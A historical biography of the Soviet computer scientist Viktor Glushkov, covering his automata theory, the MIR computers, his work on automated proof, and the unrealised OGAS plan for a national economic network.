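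Two memory elements, each holding 0 or 1, have four combinations, which is enough for three states. Let *q* record whether the last symbol was *a*, and *p* whether two *a*'s have ever come together. Both start at 0. Let *x* be 1 if the arriving symbol is *a* and 0 if it is *b*. The circuit must then satisfy three formulas:

- new *q* = *x*
- new *p* = *p* or (*q* and *x*)
- lamp = *q* and not *p*

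The device needs two memory elements and four gates (two ANDs, an OR and a NOT). Once the states have binary codes, the rest of the problem can be solved with the kind of logic that Shannon and Shestakov had already applied to circuits.

The lamp depends only on the stored state, so this is a Moore automaton. In a Mealy automaton, the output also depends on the current input symbol. Glushkov showed how to convert each kind into the other. The Moore automaton's output comes one step later, however, which matters in a real circuit.

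Another difficulty is that an automaton gives one output symbol for each input symbol, while most calculations have answers longer or shorter than the input. For an input of *n* symbols and an answer of *m* symbols, Glushkov added *m* blanks after the input and *n* blanks before the answer. Both then have length *n* + *m*, and the machine receives the whole input before it has to output the answer. The resulting automaton may need infinitely many states, however, so a finite machine still cannot perform every calculation.

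The method's main weakness was that it dealt with every state separately. Even the small fast memory of the Kyiv computer stored 41,984 binary digits, so it had 2 to the power 41,984 possible states, a number more than 12,000 digits long. Glushkov recalled that within a few years his staff moved from intuition to logical design, first of single sections and then of the whole machine. They can only have designed the whole machine by designing its parts separately and joining them. Glushkov later turned to an algebra of algorithms, which avoided listing states.

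### An article and two books

Glushkov presented the theory to mathematicians in *The Abstract Theory of Automata* (1961), a long survey in *Uspekhi Matematicheskikh Nauk* that appeared in English that October. It treats automata as algebraic objects, with sections on when two automata are equivalent, how to combine them and how they relate to semigroups, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. Glushkov said the article drew many Soviet algebraists into the subject. An East German edition followed as a booklet.

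*The Synthesis of Digital Automata*, Glushkov's book for designers, covers logical functions and their use in circuits as well as the theory of automata. Malinovsky's version of the memoirs dates it to 1961, but Glushkov's reference list in *Automata theory and structural design problems* (1965) gives Moscow, 1962. Kitov also gives 1962 and says an English translation came out in the United States.

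*Introduction to Cybernetics*, published in Kyiv in 1964, grew out of lectures that Glushkov gave from 1959 to 1962 at the university and to the city's engineers. One of its six chapters is on automata, and the others cover subjects including the theory of algorithms, pattern recognition, programming and the automation of mathematical proof. While working on the book, Glushkov spent his days at the institute and often wrote until five in the morning. At the beginning of 1963 he had a seizure, and he finished the book in hospital. The US Air Force had a rough English translation by February 1966. Heinz Zemanek, in the obituary that the IEEE Computer Society reproduces, called both books classics "even beyond the socialist countries".

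### Elections and the Lenin Prize

The Ukrainian academy elected Glushkov a corresponding member in algebra in 1958. It had announced no vacancy for him in the 1957 elections. Then Gnedenko missed the deadline for preparing the papers, and the academy postponed the elections in mathematics by a year. Glushkov felt he still had too little to show in computing. He listed two secret articles, an inventor's certificate for a storage device and a chapter in the book on the Kyiv computer, which did not come out until 1962. The academy therefore advertised the place in algebra, where he had a strong record. He became a full member of the Communist Party in November 1958.

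In 1960 Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, the head of the USSR academy's computing centre, spontaneously nominated Glushkov as a corresponding member of that academy. The Steklov Institute, the country's leading centre for mathematics, supported the nomination in a secret ballot, again mainly because of his work in algebra. Glushkov does not mention the result, so the nomination evidently failed.

The Ukrainian academy made Glushkov a full academician in 1961, this time in computing. In February 1962 the academy chose the welding specialist Boris Paton as its president, and Paton offered Glushkov the post of first vice-president. Glushkov refused it as purely administrative work and became vice-president for the physical, mathematical and technical sciences, a post he still held in January 1982. *Hlushkov, Viktor* (Onyshkevych, 1988) gives the same years for both appointments.

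In April 1964 Glushkov received the Lenin Prize, one of the highest Soviet awards. He had not expected to win. Most of the mathematicians who considered his work supported it, but the prize committee's section for instruments and computer engineering had little enthusiasm for computing and even less for theory. He credited his win to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the USSR Academy of Sciences, who spoke in his favour.

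Accounts differ on whether the prize was for a book or a series of works. In Malinovsky's version of the memoirs, Glushkov says that "my book" won it, meaning *The Synthesis of Digital Automata*. In the fuller text, the prize was for a series of works on the theory of digital automata and its application to automating computer design. It was very probably for the series, because the longer description reads like an official citation and Kitov also writes of a cycle of works. Malinovsky's version gives the wrong date for the book in the same passage. The book was presumably the main item in the series, which would explain the shorter version.

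Two months later Glushkov stood for full membership of the USSR academy. Four candidates competed for one vacancy, in "mathematics, including computational mathematics". The first round of voting left Glushkov and Yuri Linnik, a mathematician from Leningrad. The academy could vote again or add a place, and Keldysh applied for an extra one. Glushkov asked Paton to telephone Podgorny, the former Ukrainian Party leader who had helped get the Dnepr built and now worked in Moscow. (Glushkov remembered Podgorny as already head of state, but Podgorny took that office only in 1965.) Podgorny secured the second place, and the academy elected both Glushkov and Linnik.

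## Computers, machine reasoning and the planned economy, 1962–1982

Glushkov's institute designed the Promin ("ray"), a small computer for engineers. Work on it began in 1959, and a factory at Severodonetsk in eastern Ukraine started production in 1963, the year before Glushkov joined the USSR academy. Its successors were the MIR machines, named from the Russian for "machine for engineering calculations".

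### Computers for engineers

Most computers of the period used fixed circuits to carry out each instruction. In the Promin computer, each instruction started a stored sequence of smaller steps, called a microprogram, so designers could add a complicated instruction by storing a longer sequence, with few new circuits.

Glushkov used this freedom to break with the design principles associated with the American mathematician John von Neumann. As Glushkov listed them, a computer carries out instructions one at a time, each instruction gives the memory addresses of the numbers it uses, the instructions sit in the same memory as the numbers, and the set of instructions is as simple as possible. He thought these principles had made sense when every binary digit in the arithmetic unit needed at least one valve. But he expected microelectronics to make circuits very cheap, and compilers, the programs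 that translate formulas into instructions, were becoming more complicated. He therefore wanted a machine whose language was close to the one people wrote in.

To compute *y* = (*a* + *b*) × *c*, a conventional machine needed a list of instructions to fetch the number at one address, add the number at a second, multiply by the number at a third, and store the result at a fourth. On a MIR, the engineer typed something close to the formula itself, and the microprograms worked through it directly. This was slower because the machine had to decode the formula every time it used it. The delay mattered in a calculation repeated millions of times, but much less to an engineer with many short, varied problems.

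Other specialists were sceptical. At a conference in Kyiv in 1962, according to Malinovsky, Shura-Bura remarked that a computer with all the features Glushkov proposed would be larger than the building they were in. Glushkov remembered sharp criticism from everybody, including Lebedev. According to Malinovsky's book, however, Lebedev liked the proposals when he and Glushkov met at Uzhgorod in 1963. They agreed that Lebedev's institute would build supercomputers and Glushkov's would build smaller and more specialised machines. Glushkov then drew up the preliminary plans for the MIR-1 in two weeks.

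The MIR-2, which went into production in 1969, could also do algebra with symbols, in a language called Analytic. Given (*x* + 1)² − *x*², a symbolic program returns 2*x* + 1, which holds for every *x*, while an ordinary program needs a value for *x* and returns a number, such as 7 when *x* is 3. The MIR-2 could also find integrals, including ones that need a substitution. To integrate 2*x* cos(*x*²), for example, one sets *u* = *x*², whose derivative is 2*x*, and gets sin(*x*²). The user worked with the machine interactively through a display and a light pen, a sensor for pointing at things on the screen.

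Glushkov claimed that in this kind of work the MIR-2 competed with general-purpose computers that were nominally faster and had a hundred times its memory. He gave no test results, but the claim is plausible for a machine with algebra built in. He also said he had done much of the work on Analytic. Lyaletski and Verchinine (2010), in *Evidence Algorithm and System for Automated Deduction*, name his former student V. Bodnarchuk as Analytic's main creator. Both worked under Bodnarchuk as postgraduates, so they were well placed to know.

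The best-known story about these machines is that IBM bought a MIR-1 at an exhibition in London in 1967. In Malinovsky's version of the memoirs, Glushkov says IBM wanted it as evidence against American competitors who had patented step-by-step microprogramming in 1963. The fuller text of the memoirs discusses the MIR machines at some length but does not contain the story, and Malinovsky cites no document from IBM or the exhibition. The motive is also odd because Maurice Wilkes had already described microprogramming at Cambridge in 1951, though the patent may have covered a narrower method. IBM may well have bought the machine, but the reason given looks like hearsay.

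The line ended after the MIR-3. In 1979 the Novosibirsk computer scientist Andrei Ershov told Malinovsky that if the institute had kept improving it, the country would have had "the best personal computers in the world". Ershov's claim is generous, because even a good design would have needed cheap microchips in large numbers. But the MIR had the main features of a personal computer, namely a single user, a screen and a language that did not require a professional programmer. By then, Soviet industry had put most of its effort into copying the IBM 360, a family of large general-purpose machines.

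In his last big design, Glushkov rejected another of von Neumann's principles, that instructions run one at a time. In his "macro-pipeline" computer, each of many processors received a large piece of the work and could run for a long time without waiting for the others. The designs went to a factory in Penza in 1984 and 1987, after his death. The larger machine had 256 processors and an estimated speed of half a billion operations a second, but the factory made very few.

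### Machine reasoning

Glushkov saw the MIR-2's algebra as a first step towards automating mathematical proof, which he called his ultimate dream. He told Lyaletski and Verchinine that his motives were to get help with checking long, routine algebra of the kind he had met in his work on Hilbert's fifth problem, and to push existing computers to their limits.

In 1962 Glushkov published an analysis of some simple proofs in group theory and suggested that a fairly simple procedure could find them. Letichevsky and a few colleagues then went through proofs in textbooks and articles, looking for methods that a program could follow. They first reported on their prover, which ran on a Ural-1 computer, at a symposium in Lithuania in 1964. It worked roughly backwards, starting from the statement to be proved and looking for facts that would be enough to establish it.

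One theorem it proved states that the centraliser of a subgroup *P* of a group is a normal subgroup of the normaliser of *P*. The centraliser consists of the elements that commute with every element of *P*, and the normaliser consists of the elements *n* for which *n*⁻¹*Pn* = *P*. The main step is to show that if *z* is in the centraliser and *n* is in the normaliser, then *nzn*⁻¹ commutes with every *p* in *P*, and so is in the centraliser. Let *q* = *n*⁻¹*pn*, which is in *P*, so *z* commutes with it. Since *p* = *nqn*⁻¹, we get (*nzn*⁻¹)*p* = *nzqn*⁻¹ = *nqzn*⁻¹ = *p*(*nzn*⁻¹). Glushkov thought a machine could do this proof because a student would find it routine.

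In 1970 Glushkov named the project the Evidence Algorithm, using "evidence" to mean obviousness. The axioms of a theory are obvious, and so is anything that follows from them by one simple logical step. A program can keep taking such steps and treat every result as obvious, but after enough steps the results are no longer obvious to a person. Glushkov proposed to expand what the program treated as obvious by adding known lemmas, definitions and methods of proof, until it included real theorems.

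He also wanted mathematicians to be able to write for the machine in something like their own language. Where a logician might write Subgroup(*H*, *G*), his students' Theory Language allowed the equivalent of "*H* is a subgroup of *G*". The program went through a text in this language one statement at a time, trying to prove each from the earlier statements it might depend on, and prompted the user for help when it failed. The team first ran the whole system in 1976–77 and showed it publicly in Kyiv in November 1978. It checked proofs with human help, much as later proof assistants do, and was well short of a machine that discovers mathematics.

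Glushkov's work on language was briefer. He and Alexander Stogny wrote a program that read Russian sentences and recorded which words could sensibly go together, so that it could reject a sentence like "the chair stands on the ceiling", which is grammatical but doesn't fit the real world. He presented it at the 1962 congress of the International Federation for Information Processing in Munich and recalled that it caused a sensation among the Americans. Malinovsky's version dates the report to 1961, but the fuller text correctly gives 1962. The work stopped when Stogny moved to another subject.

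In 1959 Glushkov set the task of building a robot arm, but the project stalled because he could find nobody at the institute who liked working with mechanisms. He believed that with good workshops he could have had the world's first by 1963, but an American industrial robot, the Unimate, was already at work in a General Motors factory in 1961.

The algebra of algorithms, Glushkov's way of avoiding long lists of states, had more lasting results. In the mid-1960s he began to treat programs as objects to calculate with, much as regular expressions describe sets of strings. The algebra consists of operators, which change the data, and conditions, which are true or false. One builds larger programs from smaller ones by running one after another, choosing between two according to a condition, or repeating one until a condition holds.

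Some of its laws look obvious. "If *c*, do *A* and then *D*; otherwise do *B* and then *D*" has the same effect as "if *c*, do *A*, otherwise *B*; then do *D*", and the second program is shorter. Moving *D* ahead of the test is harder, because *D* may change whether *c* is true. Glushkov therefore included an operation that gives the condition "*c* will be true after *D*". If *D* adds 1 to a whole number *x*, and *c* is "*x* is greater than 10", the new condition is "*x* is greater than 9". A designer can use such laws to simplify a program, or the microprogram inside a computer, and know that it still does the same thing, however many states the memory has.

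Glushkov set few limits on what machines might eventually do. Speaking in Kyiv in 1959, he described a computer built like a brain, which would become possible once designers could connect billions of elements and process data throughout the memory. In 1982 he looked forward to machines that would set up experiments, test hypotheses and build theories, at first in dialogue with scientists and then independently. The limits he named applied to the machines of his own day. A machine could refine a computer's design, but the original idea still had to come from a person. He called the MIR-2's intelligence primitive because it followed algebraic rules that people worked out long before cybernetics.

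### The plan for OGAS

Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel and computer specialist (not the biographer cited earlier), proposed a forerunner of Glushkov's largest project. In January 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, urging the use of computers to manage the economy. The authorities agreed to speed up computer production, and that autumn Kitov proposed a single network of military computing centres. The historian Slava Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the centres would have little military work in peacetime and could spend the time on economic problems. The military did not want to share the centres. Kitov had also sharply criticised the Defence Ministry in his report, and he lost his post and his Party membership. Glushkov knew this when he took up the idea, and Kitov later became his deputy for work with the defence industries.

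In November 1962 Keldysh took Glushkov to see Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, who put Glushkov in charge of a commission to prepare a plan. A planned economy has no market to bring supply and demand together, so planners must make thousands of targets fit one another. More tractors need more steel, more steel needs more coal, and more coal needs more mining machinery, which itself needs steel. Soviet statisticians were still doing the arithmetic on mechanical calculators designed in 1939. Glushkov spent a week at the Central Statistical Administration, sat in on work at Gosplan, the state planning committee, and visited about a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963 alone.

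The economist Vasily Nemchinov had proposed large computing centres where officials would bring their problems. Glushkov wanted the centres linked, so that an authorised user anywhere could reach data held anywhere else. Malinovsky summarises the plan as calling for about 200 regional and 10,000 local centres. In the dictation that Malinovsky prints, Glushkov gives about 100 centres in the large cities and 20,000 smaller ones, so the numbers probably changed between drafts.

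Glushkov estimated that the whole system, later called OGAS, would take 15 to 20 years and cost 20 billion roubles. He told Kosygin that it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He expected it to begin paying for itself in the first five years and to bring in at least 100 billion roubles over fifteen. Nothing on that scale existed to test his projections against.

Glushkov had wanted the plan to include electronic money, but Keldysh persuaded him to leave it out as too controversial. At the first review, the commission removed all the economic models, and officials burned that part, so its mathematics is lost. Vadim Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, argued that his agency already supplied all the information the state needed. In November 1964 the government gave the project to his agency to rework. Two years later the project passed to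 Gosplan, which by Glushkov's account had done nothing by 1968. Meanwhile, economists who favoured giving factories more freedom and judging them by profit told Kosygin, now prime minister, that their reform would cost only the paper for the decree.

News of ARPANET, the American computer network of 1969, revived the proposal. Glushkov asked for a state committee with the authority to carry it out, like those the nuclear and space programmes had. The Politburo, the Party's highest body, considered his request on 1 October 1970, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. The date fits Glushkov's recollection that Kosygin was away at the funeral of the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, which took place that day.

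In Glushkov's account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, told the meeting about a poultry farm where a computer switched on music when a hen laid an egg, and suggested automating all poultry farms first. The Politburo rejected the proposed committee and instead approved a department within an existing one, and a network of computing centres without the economic models. Glushkov warned that economic trouble would force the leaders to return to the question in the later 1970s. He then declined a senior post in charge of the reduced scheme because he expected it to fail and did not want to share the blame.

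### Factory systems

The Ukrainian Party leader, Petro Shelest, told Glushkov to stop lobbying for OGAS and build automated management systems for factories. Glushkov had already been working on such systems since 1965, when the director of a television factory in Lviv heard him lecture and offered his plant. Skurikhin went there with fifteen people and in about two years had a system running, which won a Ukrainian State Prize in 1970.

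The next system, for a radio plant at Kuntsevo near Moscow, was meant to be a standard that other factories could copy. Glushkov estimated that this took 25 to 30 times as much initial work, because the software had to cover tasks found at any similar plant, with each factory's details held in tables. He also wanted the computer to follow a timetable, with the right tapes loaded before each job began. IBM's operating systems suited a computing centre, where jobs arrived at random, but a factory ran mostly the same jobs at known times.

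Glushkov got orders signed requiring 600 systems in nine ministries to follow the Kuntsevo design. Only the Ministry of Machine Building actually followed it, installing at least 50 systems, because it had started late and had little of its own to protect. Most of the other ministries put the Kuntsevo name on systems they already had.

### Why the network was not built

Malinovsky's explanation is that scientific control of the economy would have taken power away from the Party and its officials. A remark by Andrei Kirilenko, a secretary of the Central Committee, gives this some support. He told Glushkov that one of his own speeches to the workers raised a factory's output by more than a computer did. But Kirilenko also helped to bring the plan before the Politburo. Two years later, Glushkov learned that Garbuzov had turned Kosygin, the prime minister, against the new committee by warning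 him that the Party would use it to check on the government. If so, the Party's defence of its own power was only part of the reason for the opposition, because Kosygin was afraid of the Party.

In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), Gerovitch agrees that computerised planning threatened the hierarchy, but he finds resistance at every level of the bureaucracy. Agencies could delay the reform with endless reviews and reorganisations instead of rejecting it. Once these delays had weakened the economic reform, the network no longer had a clear purpose. His article *InterNyet*, quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), adds that the reformers depended on a tool whose uses the government itself defined.

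Gerovitch also describes how scarce computers were, a practical obstacle that Malinovsky passes over. All of Lithuania had nine in 1968, and Moscow's institute for mathematical economics, founded in 1963 to develop a national system, got its first in 1967 and had to put it in a local school. It is hard to see how the country could have equipped ten thousand centres.

Benjamin Peters, an American media historian, emphasizes rivalry between institutions. He says in ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that the first global networks arose because American capitalists behaved like socialists. The American state paid for ARPANET and its researchers cooperated, whereas Soviet ministries competed with one another for money and control. A reviewer for Furtherfield calls this thesis specious and complains that Peters's book, *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), has too little on how OGAS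 would have worked. The complaint about technical detail may be fair, but the Kuntsevo orders, the statisticians' objections and the army's answer to Kitov are all examples of the rivalry Peters describes.

The comparison with ARPANET, which was meant to let research groups share computers, is weaker because OGAS was meant to run an economy. Even if the ministries had cooperated, better data might not have produced better plans, a problem that did not arise for ARPANET. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who advised the American government on Soviet cybernetics in 1962, doubted that anyone knew how to make good use of the data the Soviet Union already collected.

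Glushkov came to suspect that the CIA had used disinformation about computers to influence the Central Committee, but he offered no evidence. The agency's analysts did take Soviet cybernetics seriously and, according to Gerovitch, greatly overestimated it.

### Last years and reputation

Glushkov continued teaching during these projects. Courses the institute had started at Kyiv University grew into a Faculty of Cybernetics, and its staff taught schoolchildren at a summer academy in Crimea. He was chief editor of the *Encyclopedia of Cybernetics*, published in Ukrainian and Russian. Malinovsky dates it to 1974 and says that more than half of its roughly one hundred leading contributors came from the institute. His book *The Fundamentals of Paperless Information Technology*, on replacing paper documents with computer records, appeared in 1982.

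Glushkov won the USSR State Prize twice. He recalled winning the first, for the MIR-1, in 1969, but the encyclopedia entry reproduced in *When communism tried to create its own* (2025) gives 1968, which is more likely because the dates he recalled are often off by a year or two. He shared the second, in 1977, with Kapitonova and V. P. Derkach for the theory of computer design, including the algebra of algorithms.

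In December 1981 *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, printed an article by Glushkov and a co-author in favour of OGAS. By then he had a brain tumour. He dictated his memoirs in intensive care between 3 and 11 January 1982. When an assistant to the defence minister came to ask if the minister could help, Glushkov answered angrily, "Ask him for a tank!" Malinovsky calls those nine days the last of Glushkov's life, but he died on 30 January. Malinovsky's edition mixes the dictation with colleagues' recollections and includes the story of the Politburo meeting. The fuller English text has much more about running the institute but only a few lines on the national network.

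The Ukrainian government renamed the institute after him, and in 1996 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Alexander Palagin, a deputy director of the institute in Kyiv, writes in his preface to the memoirs that many of Glushkov's ideas remain undeveloped. A Moscow biography, *Kitov from cybernetics to digital economics* (2020), stresses Soviet firsts in computing, especially Kitov's 1959 network plan, which weakens Glushkov's claim to have been the first in the world with the idea.

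Writers elsewhere mostly encounter Glushkov through OGAS. New East Digital Archive discusses it alongside Cybersyn, the telex network that Salvador Allende's government built to plan the Chilean economy. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, treats it as the most ambitious of several failed Soviet networks. The entry reproduced in 2025 lists Peters's book among its references, along with the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*.
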